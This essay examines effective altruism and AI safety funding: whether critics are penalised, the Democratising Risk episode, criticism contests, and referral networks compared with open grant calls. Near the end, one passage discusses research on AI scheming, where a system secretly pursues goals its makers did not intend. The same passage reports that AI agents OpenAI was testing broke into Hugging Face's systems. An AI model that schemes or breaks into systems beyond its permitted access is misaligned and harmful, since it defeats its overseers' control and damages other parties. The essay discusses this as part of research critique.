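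The number of anonymous accounts is also weak evidence that critics are punished. One commenter on *The number of burner accounts is too damn high* suspected that people were copying each other's fear. When some people say that critics suffer, others post anonymously, and their posts make the claim look true. Another commenter said that people probably cite fear of losing a job too often, because it is a respectable excuse for hiding one's name and fear of embarrassment isn't. One anonymous user wasn't afraid of effective altruists and was happy to express the same views at their local group, but didn't want a journalist to quote them.

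There was some reason for suspicion, though. The Centre for Effective Altruism had once considered, then dropped, a scheme for scoring conference applicants. According to an article quoted in the discussion, the scheme gave low scores to people working on global poverty and high ones to people working on AI or at effective altruist organisations. One commenter on *Speak the truth, even if your voice trembles* used to think that people who feared losing jobs over their opinions were irrational. Then an organisation immediately rejected the commenter's application because the commenter wasn't convinced of longtermism, the view that improving the long-term future is a key moral priority. The commenter had published these doubts in a post that had become recommended reading in the movement's handbook.

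The commenter thought the rejection was perfectly fair. The organisation wanted staff who shared its aims, and it explained its decision politely. But an applicant who needs a salary loses the job whether the employer is punishing criticism or looking for staff who agree with it.

### Cremer and Kemp's paper

In December 2021, Carla Zoe Cremer of Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute and Luke Kemp of Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk posted *Democratising Risk*, a paper that criticised their own field. They argued that existing ways of studying existential risk were not yet fit for purpose and might even increase harm. They objected that the most influential approach depended on moral values that most people don't hold.

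In an EA Forum post also called *Democratising Risk*, Cremer described writing the paper. More than 20 people had reviewed it, and she and Kemp had chosen about half of them because they were likely to disagree. Many gave careful and helpful criticism. Others, often senior scholars, tried to stop the paper from being published. They said in private that criticising central figures in effective altruism could cut off money from funders such as Open Philanthropy. Cremer and Kemp wrote that they had lost sleep, friends, collaborators and mentors over the paper, and that they didn't know whether the fears about funding were justified.

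Several funders replied in the discussion. One grantmaker wrote that such criticisms "wouldn't count as a black mark against you or your institutions". Another commenter said that whoever had given the warning didn't speak for Open Philanthropy. Will MacAskill, a co-founder of effective altruism, apologised for what Cremer and Kemp had gone through and invited people to ask him for money for similar work. A reader about to start a job at Open Philanthropy couldn't find any recent grants from it to Kemp's centre, so the centre seemed to have no Open Philanthropy funding to lose. Cremer's institute had received a steady flow of grants, and the reader found it inconceivable that one paper would end them.

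Cremer largely agreed about Open Philanthropy. She had asked the worried scholars for evidence and found their arguments unconvincing, and her own experience with the funder suggested the opposite. She was concerned instead that people with influence over junior researchers' jobs and funding had believed the threat and acted on it. If her account is right, dissenters faced real consequences in this case even though no funder had threatened anyone. Two other people in the discussion said they had also heard warnings that criticism could endanger funding.

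One reader suggested a less selfish motive for such warnings. A few rich donors supplied most of the movement's money, partly because they trusted its central figures. Someone might therefore discourage criticism of those figures to protect everyone's funding.

Serious faults in the paper could also explain the hostile reviews. One commenter thought it tried to cover too much and often asserted things without arguing for them. It also skipped obvious replies, such as the case for developing protective technologies faster than dangerous ones. Cremer said a reviewer had also called the paper polemical. She answered that it was meant to list open questions, and that reviewers demanded far more proof from it than from orthodox papers. She had also noticed that reviewers who identified more strongly with effective altruism reacted worse.

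That pattern fits both explanations. A committed effective altruist is more likely to take offence, but also more likely to know which counterarguments the paper left out. To separate the two explanations, someone could give similar reviewers two papers of equal quality, one with orthodox conclusions and one without, and compare the scores. Poor quality could justify a harsh review or a rejected grant application, but it wouldn't explain why reviewers warned the authors about funders.

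Readers later learned that Émile Torres, a prominent public opponent of longtermism, had worked on an early draft. Some thought the omission deceptive and trusted Cremer's account less. Cremer replied that the paper had since changed completely, and that the people whose reactions she described hadn't known about Torres's involvement. She acknowledged that she and Kemp had worried that readers would dismiss the arguments because of Torres's name. Loury's theory predicts this kind of worry, since a critic who wants the field to improve has good reason to avoid being mistaken for one who wants it to fail.

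Cremer and Kemp (2024) republished *Democratising Risk* as a chapter in *An Anthology of Global Risk*, and Cremer wrote in the original discussion that effective altruists had so far been kind to her since the paper came out. But people still cite the episode as a warning. Vandaele (2025), in *How Democratic Is Effective Altruism*, introduced an essay by Bob Jacobs that referred to the episode, and a reader who liked the essay complained that it made the situation seem more one-sided than it was.

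### Critics who did well

Other critics have, like NunoSempere, kept their standing, and some have gained from speaking out. One commenter in the discussion of burner accounts had criticised at least eleven organisations, including MIRI, the Long-Term Future Fund and Open Philanthropy, and guessed that this had been good for him overall. A researcher who had argued that most of the movement's spending was highly suboptimal said that people had rewarded him for it. An academic with a blog devoted to criticising effective altruism regularly received invitations to speak at its events. He found effective altruists more tolerant of criticism than many other communities he belonged to, though he had sometimes been frightened.

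A leader of Rethink Priorities, a research organisation, wrote that it doesn't consider people's forum history at all when hiring, and that several of the forum's highest-karma users work there. A colleague added that a good post could lead to an invitation to apply, but that applicants then had to do well on the same tests as everyone else.

These people chose to describe their own experience, and most were already well known or had secure jobs. Their accounts are good evidence that the field doesn't punish every critic, but weaker evidence about the risks to a newcomer who depends on one grant.

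Prizes are a more deliberate attempt to encourage criticism. The 2022 contest for criticism of effective altruism awarded $120,000, or about $350 per entry. If Hanna expected to win $350, a 0.12% chance that she would lose all five patrons, and their $300,000, for entering would cancel out the gain. If she were certain to win $3,900, the average for winners, it would take a 1.3% chance. The recognition may well be worth more to her than the money.

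One of the contest's entries warned about conflicts of interest and about taking money from cryptocurrency billionaires such as Sam Bankman-Fried. It won nothing, and FTX collapsed a few months later. The result doesn't show that the judges disliked the subject, since more than 90% of entries won nothing. But the author had used a pseudonym for fear of harming their career, even though the organisers had asked for criticism.

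The philosopher Michael Plant spent years urging GiveWell to take measures of happiness more seriously, and felt that before 2021 its staff more or less dismissed him. GiveWell later paid him tens of thousands of dollars in a contest for criticism, according to a commenter who thought this proved that funders meant what they said. Plant replied that such payments can reduce people's fear without removing it. Another reader pointed out that Plant had criticised a method. Accusing a manager of favouring a friend carries a different kind of risk, and contests seldom reward such accusations.

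Open Philanthropy's staff also collected examples of its employees and grantees criticising frontier labs, because some people doubted that this was common. A staff member posted a colleague's list of 32 links, mostly to posts on X from 2024. It also included an open letter asking AI companies to let employees warn the public about risks, and a report card on the companies' safety practices. Several grantees had signed the letter or helped grade the companies. A reader questioned some entries, and the staff member agreed that two were by journalists whose publication Open Philanthropy had never funded. A third entry stayed on the list because Open Philanthropy had funded the writer's organisation in 2022.

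The remaining 30 links are fairly strong evidence that people could criticise labs and still work for Open Philanthropy or receive its money. The staff member called the links a convenience sample, and six came from one researcher, so they can't show how many people held back. They also concern criticism of labs, whereas Hanna worries about criticising a plan that her funders like. She would be more reassured by a list of grantees who had publicly attacked Open Philanthropy's own decisions and then had their grants renewed.

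### Other reasons to keep quiet

People also avoid criticising others publicly for reasons unrelated to punishment. Hanna might send her criticism to the researchers first because she likes them and wants to let them fix the plan. One of Gaensbauer's readers had found organisations receptive to private criticism of their tactics, and expected them to be more defensive about public criticism of particular people. He thought this defensiveness might do little harm, because personal criticism is harder to get right and can be more destructive. Such tact is normal in any workplace, but it keeps outsiders from learning about problems that people discuss only in private.

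Many others aren't persuaded by Hanna's argument. They aren't suppressing dissent, and neither is someone who has never thought about it. Hanna would be wrong to assume that every silent colleague agrees with her, just as a funder would be wrong to assume that nobody does.

Researchers could separate these motives with a survey that protected people's answers well enough. They could ask respondents whether, in the past year, they had kept a criticism of a funder or organisation to themselves mainly because they feared losing money, work or friends. Each respondent would first toss a coin in private, then answer "yes" if it came up heads and tell the truth if it came up tails, so nobody could tell whether a particular "yes" came from the coin. If 60% of people answered "yes", about 50 percentage points would come from the coin and the other 10 from people who told the truth. Since only about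 half the group would have been telling the truth, about 20% of the whole group would have kept quiet mainly out of fear.

This method protects a yes-or-no answer better than it could protect the criticism itself. A former funder noted that grantees with a specific complaint usually can't say much without revealing which grant they mean, even in an anonymous survey. Organisations could still learn from offering different ways to object and seeing who uses them. An anonymous form should attract more people who are afraid, while a private meeting should suit people who are being tactful. Neither would produce much criticism from people who think the plan is fine.

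## What funding through trusted networks gains and loses

Suppose the Anthropic engineer who supports Hanna's nonprofit asks her to distribute another $2 million to individual AI safety researchers. She would then be a gatekeeper too. She could advertise the money and read every application, or she could ask a few people she trusts whom they would fund.

A grantmaker can decide more quickly by asking friends whom to fund than by taking applications. Her friends know things that she would not learn from an application form, such as who finishes projects and who admits that an experiment has failed. They may also persuade her to back a strange idea before there is much evidence for it. AI safety got some of its early money this way.

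But Hanna's friends can only suggest people they have heard of. If they misjudge someone, the next funder may ask the same friends and repeat the mistake. Outsiders also have less reason to believe research when its author, funder and referee all know one another.

### The cost of reading every application

Suppose an open call would bring in 400 applicants, 20 of them excellent, and Hanna needs five hours to judge each one. Her friends could instead give her a list of 40 of those 400 people, 12 of them excellent.

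| What Hanna reads | Hours | Excellent people found | Hours per excellent person |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 400 applications | 2,000 | 20 | 100 |
| The 40 on her friends' list | 200 | 12 | 17 |
| The other 360, after the list | 1,800 | 8 | 225 |

Using the list, Hanna finds excellent people in a sixth of the time. Once she has read it, finding each further excellent person takes her 225 hours, because only one in 45 of the remaining applicants is that good.

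Whether 225 hours is too much depends on who does the reading. If Hanna could pay a competent reader $100 an hour, finding each extra person would cost $22,500, which seems reasonable for a grant of $100,000. But Coefficient Giving has suggested that a new grantmaker would direct more than $30 million in their first year. For someone working 2,000 hours a year, that is $15,000 an hour, so 1,800 hours of reading would delay about $27 million of other grants. A busy grantmaker therefore has a good reason to rely on referrals, but that reason is weaker for a funder that can hire and train more readers.

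These figures leave out the applicants' time. If the form takes ten hours to fill in, 400 people spend a total of 4,000 hours on it, twice as long as Hanna spends reading, and at least 380 of them get nothing.

The 12 out of 20 is the least certain number, because a funder that uses only referrals can follow the careers of the people it chose but never finds out how many excellent people its contacts didn't mention.

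### If the missing eight think differently

Suppose there are two approaches to the problem Hanna wants to solve, each with an independent 50% chance of being workable. If an approach is workable, each excellent researcher who tries it has a 20% chance of success. Hanna's friends all prefer the first approach, and so do the 12 excellent researchers on their list.

| Researchers Hanna funds | Chance that at least one succeeds |
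|---|---|
| 12 on the first approach | 47% |
| 20 on the first approach | 49% |
| 12 on the first and 8 on the second | 69% |
| 8 on the first and 4 on the second | 59% |

If the missing eight would do the same kind of work as the others, finding them raises the chance of success by less than 3 percentage points, and Hanna could reasonably skip the 1,800 hours. If they would try the second approach, finding them raises it by 22 points. Variety helps even if she can fund only 12 people, since moving four of the grants to the second approach raises the chance from 47% to 59%.

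This depends on the second approach being a reasonable bet. If it had only a 10% chance of being workable, the extra eight people would bring the total to 51%. Hanna's friends may well think it is a bad bet, so she needs to know how far to trust their judgement of work unlike their own.

### Do experts favour work like theirs?

The best evidence comes from medicine. Li (2017), in *Expertise versus Bias in Evaluation*, found that reviewers on the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) committees that judge grant applications were both better informed and more biased about projects in their own area.

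An earlier draft, *Expertise vs. Bias in Evaluation* (2013), covers almost 100,000 applications. Li treated a reviewer as close to an applicant if the reviewer had cited the applicant's work in the past five years. Good scientists get more citations, so they also tend to have more close reviewers. To separate closeness from quality, Li compared applicants at the same meeting who had the same number of close reviewers but differed in how many of those were permanent members, who have more influence than temporary ones. Li measured quality by counting citations to papers that applicants published on the proposed topic around the time of the decision. This measure worked even for rejected applicants, because many had nearly finished the research before they applied.

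In the draft, each extra close permanent member raised an applicant's chance of funding by about 3%, for example from 21.4% to 22.1%, as much as a moderate improvement in quality would have. But committees with such members were better at telling strong applications from weak ones. Excluding close reviewers would lower the average quality of funded projects by around 3%, according to the American Economic Association's *How can we make sure the best medical science gets funded?* (2017). The gain from expertise was therefore only slightly larger than the loss from bias.

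Hanna should be careful about applying this to her friends. The NIH doesn't let an applicant's co-authors, advisers or colleagues take part in the decision, so Li's close reviewers knew the subject but usually had no such tie to the applicant. The study supports asking experts about an application much more strongly than it supports asking the applicant's friends.

It also leaves out people who never applied. In Love's *When the Experts Are Biased*, Li asks whether a researcher who expected the NIH to be biased against her field would put as much effort into her research or her application. A 3% gain in the quality of funded projects might not be worthwhile if the expectation of bias drives good people away for years.

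An experiment at an American medical school found the opposite bias. For *Looking Across and Looking Beyond the Knowledge Frontier*, Boudreau, Guinan and colleagues (2016) recruited 142 researchers to score 150 short proposals about hormone-related disease. Each researcher got 15 proposals at random and didn't know who had written them or what other reviewers thought. On a scale from 1 to 10, reviewers scored the proposals closest to their own expertise about one point lower than the most distant ones, probably because experts notice more flaws.

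The difference in procedure may explain the conflict with Li's results. NIH reviewers knew the applicants' names and discussed their work as a group, so they had more opportunity to argue for their own area. If so, hiding names might reduce favouritism, but experts would still be harsher than outsiders.

Boudreau and colleagues also measured each proposal's novelty by checking how many of its keyword pairs had never appeared together in the medical literature. Scores rose with novelty up to a point, then fell for the most novel proposals. This finding is less secure than the one about expertise because it relies on adjustments for topic, the author's record and other features of the proposal. Without those adjustments, the link between novelty and scores was small enough to be due to chance. Very novel proposals may also be worse on average.

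If panels do mark down the most unusual ideas, one trusted person with a budget could fund some of them. That is the best argument for letting Hanna act on a friend's enthusiasm. But an idea that most people find strange may seem normal to her friends. AI safety seemed normal to its first donors, so their support is only weak evidence that today's funders would back an idea they themselves find strange.

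### Long grants and wide acquaintance

Trust can also mean leaving researchers alone once they have the money. Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Manso (2011), in *Incentives and Creativity*, compared scientists funded by the Howard Hughes Medical Institute with similarly accomplished scientists who relied mainly on NIH grants. The institute funds people instead of projects, tolerates early failure and lets researchers change direction. NIH grants have shorter review cycles and less flexible goals. The institute's scientists produced nearly twice as many papers in the most-cited 1% and were more likely to explore new topics, but they also had more flops.

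They also had more money, which may explain part of the difference. And the institute chose them through a tough competition among people who already had good records, so the study doesn't support quick decisions based on a friend's word. It suggests that Hanna should choose carefully and then give people time. Her own first grant lasted six months, so she had to start looking for the next one almost as soon as she had settled in.

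Hanna's choice of advisers matters too. In *Structural Holes and Good Ideas*, Burt (2004) asked 673 supply managers at a large American electronics company how they would improve its supply chain, and got 455 ideas. Two senior managers then rated the ideas on a five-point scale without knowing whose they were.

| The manager's contacts | Average rating | Ideas that both judges dismissed |
|---|---|---|
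| Mostly didn't know one another | 2.4 | 14% |
| Formed a tight circle | 1.5 | 43% |

The pattern remained when Burt took rank, age and education into account. It doesn't prove that meeting more varied people gives someone better ideas, because curious people may both meet more varied people and have better ideas. The judges also ran large business units, so they may have favored ideas that connected different parts of the company.

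Still, the study suggests an easy way for Hanna to improve her list. If her five advisers all eat lunch together, she could replace two of them with, say, a security engineer at a bank and a statistician in Manila. The new advisers might know fewer people in AI safety, but they are more likely to know some of the missing eight.

### Fast Grants and the FTX Future Fund

A funder can move quickly without relying on referrals. In spring 2020, the economist Tyler Cowen and Stripe's CEO, Patrick Collison, thought the NIH was too slow to fund research on COVID-19. They started Fast Grants and, with Collison's brother John, raised more than $50 million. Fortune (2023) reports that the first grants went out within 48 hours.

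The application took 30 minutes or less, according to Research Money's *A philanthropy-backed experiment in fast, flexible funding for COVID-19 delivered results*. The organisers expected a few hundred applications at most but received 4,000 serious ones within a week (RealKM, 2021). They made more than 260 grants in 2020. At half an hour each, the 4,000 applicants spent about 2,000 hours in total, half as much as Hanna's 400 applicants would spend on a ten-hour form.

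The organisers could decide this quickly partly because they accepted only lead researchers who were already working on COVID-19. Universities had done much of the vetting when they hired these people. Someone like Hanna, who left university to work alone, would have been ineligible, and a funder would need longer to check her.

In a survey of Fast Grants recipients, 64% said their work would not have happened without the grant, and another 32% said it had sped the work up by a few months. Cowen reported these results in Marginal Revolution's *What we learned doing Fast Grants* (2021). One recipient, a Yale team that developed a saliva test, had been unable to get timely money from its own school. Recipients have reason to be generous about a grant, though, and the survey didn't compare them with rejected applicants. The results are decent evidence that the money was useful, but they do little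 to show that the organisers picked the best projects.

In 2022, the FTX Future Fund invited 21 people to become regranters, trusting them to give away its money in AI safety and other fields. Each typically got between $250,000 and a few million dollars to grant over about six months. The fund reasoned that large funders don't always know about the best opportunities. It also ran an open call, and in its first public update it described the two programs as its main tests of how to give money away.

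The fund's staff thought their other activities produced more than twice as much value per hour as open calls. One reader asked whether this counted the time regranters spent, and noted that open calls probably took more of the applicants' time. The estimate was only the staff's impression a few months after the fund opened, when few projects could have shown results.

By June 2022 the fund had spent $132 million on 262 grants and investments across several causes, according to a Reuters report cited in The Deep Dive's *Future Fund Beneficiaries Still Scrambling Months After FTX Collapse*. FTX went bankrupt in November, before anyone could properly compare regranting with the open call. Months later, some recipients had no funding and others feared they would have to return the money.

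FTX's bankruptcy shows that trust can fail on the donor's side. A regranter could check a researcher's work, but probably had no way to check FTX's accounts and had to rely on other people's confidence in Sam Bankman-Fried. The bankruptcy doesn't show that regranters chose bad projects.

### Is AI safety too insular?

In late 2025 the journalist Celia Ford argued in Transformer that in escaping some of academia's faults, AI safety had also cut itself off from academia's strengths. She wrote that because funders and researchers share a few buildings in a few cities, they can mistake groupthink for truth, and a handful of ideas can dominate.

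Ford's main example is the boom in mechanistic interpretability, the study of models' internal workings. Dan Hendrycks, director of the Center for AI Safety, has called the enthusiasm "misguided" and attributed it to Anthropic's leaders and grantmakers associated with them. Academics who study language processing complained that newcomers ignored their conferences and reinvented their methods. If they are right, a funder could have saved money by showing some of the proposals to one of them.

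The boom may have had other causes, such as the subject's appeal to students. Google DeepMind, a large employer, was already pulling back from some of this work when Ford's article appeared. Hendrycks is himself a prominent figure in AI safety, and Transformer gets most of its money from Coefficient Giving. Both examples suggest that insiders and their funders tolerate some criticism, but neither shows that the criticism changes where grants go.

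The criticism that this research has weak credibility with outsiders is harder to answer. David Krueger, a Montreal professor, wrote in 2023 that safety researchers outside universities had told him they didn't publish at machine learning conferences because they already worked with everyone they wanted to talk to, didn't know how to write that kind of paper, or were too busy. The first reason makes sense for someone who only needs to convince colleagues, but working closely with those colleagues doesn't help a sceptical computer scientist or a government decide whether to believe the result.

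Navaie's pilot is consistent with this, since none of its ten alignment papers cited an independent check of its main claim. Nine discussed their own limitations or remaining risks, but the papers gave outsiders little material for testing the work, and only one passed his test for transparency.

Sending every paper to a conference wouldn't solve this. Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research told Transformer that even the fastest conferences take about three months, which is a long time in AI. Conference reviewers are also unpaid and overworked, and some have ChatGPT do the review. A funder could get a quicker and perhaps better check by paying an outside expert to spend a week looking for flaws in an important result.

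Christopher Summerfield and colleagues, many of them at Britain's AI Security Institute, made a more specific criticism in 2025. They compared research on scheming, in which an AI system secretly pursues goals its makers didn't intend, with attempts to teach language to apes in the 1960s and 1970s. Some ape researchers had treated striking anecdotes as signs of grammar. Herbert Terrace had hoped to show that a chimpanzee called Nim could form sentences, but after studying video recordings, he concluded in 1979 that Nim had mostly been imitating his teachers or responding to their prompts.

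Summerfield and colleagues worried that scheming research could go wrong in the same way. A small, overlapping group of authors from a close community had written most of the papers, and many of them already expected dangerous AI soon. The critics took the risk seriously and wanted more rigorous research on it.

One reply is that AI is much easier to test than a chimpanzee. Researchers can run the same model thousands of times, change one instruction, and let a rival team repeat the experiment. Some newer evidence also needs less interpretation. In 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face's systems, and the break-in happened regardless of what the agents were trying to do.

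This reply deals with the suspicion that worries about AI agents rest only on anecdotes. Controlled experiments are still needed, because we can't tell from a break-in whether a model was hiding a goal or clumsily following its instructions, though being able to repeat an experiment helps only if someone does.

The critics were close to the field they criticised, because their institute employs many AI safety researchers and funds others. But the government funds the institute, so they had less to fear from the field's donors than Hanna would.

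### Combining referrals with open applications

Hanna could read her friends' list carefully, spend half an hour on each of the other 360 applications, and then give the best 40 of those the full five hours. This would take 380 hours on top of the 200 for the list, compared with 1,800 hours to read all 360 in full.

| Excellent people among the 40 she picks | Extra hours per excellent person |
|---|---|
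| 1 | 380 |
| 2 | 190 |
| 4 | 95 |

Picking 40 of the 360 at random would catch about one of the missing eight. So the quick look only has to do somewhat better than chance to beat reading everything, which takes 225 hours for each excellent person found. If the quick look catches four, Hanna finds 16 of the 20 excellent people in 580 hours, or about 36 hours each.

Outside reviewers could help with the quick look, because they are less likely to reject an application just for using unfamiliar vocabulary. But Hanna shouldn't compare their scores directly with insiders' scores, because in the medical school experiment, reviewers who had never published on the disease gave scores 0.37 points higher on average. She could correct for this by comparing each score with the same reviewer's average. For a technical proposal, she could also ask an expert with no tie to the applicant to explain its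 strengths and flaws, then let someone outside the expert's school of thought decide.

Some science funders have used partial lotteries, in which reviewers remove the weak applications and the funder picks among the rest at random. New Zealand's Health Research Council has done this since 2013 for small grants for unusual ideas. In a survey of its applicants published in 2020, 63% of respondents thought a lottery was acceptable for these grants, but only 40% supported one for other kinds of grant. The survey did not test whether lotteries lead to better discoveries.

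A lottery makes the most sense for applicants near the cut-off. In the experiment by Boudreau and colleagues, differences between proposals explained only 26% of the variation in scores, while differences between reviewers explained 19%. Two applicants with nearly equal scores could easily have finished in the opposite order with other reviewers. But a lottery among all 400 applicants would be wasteful, because Li found that expert reviewers can tell good applications from bad ones to some extent.

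An open lottery would also have been fairer to Jonas, the equally good researcher who lost to Hanna when a fund effectively chose between them at random. If the fund had announced that it was drawing lots between two excellent applicants, Jonas could have told the next funder that he had reached the draw, and Hanna's grant would have looked less like proof that she was better. Lotteries would also allow a cleaner comparison of winners and losers than the Dutch cut-off did.

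Hanna can also use chance to check her friends' list. Each year she could randomly pick 36 of the 360 applicants who aren't on it and read their applications in full, which would take 180 hours. If eight of the 360 are excellent, she has about a 57% chance of finding at least one in the first year, so she could conclude little from a single year without one. After ten similar years, she would expect to have found about eight. She could then roughly estimate how many excellent people her friends miss, and see whether those people think differently from the ones her friends recommend.
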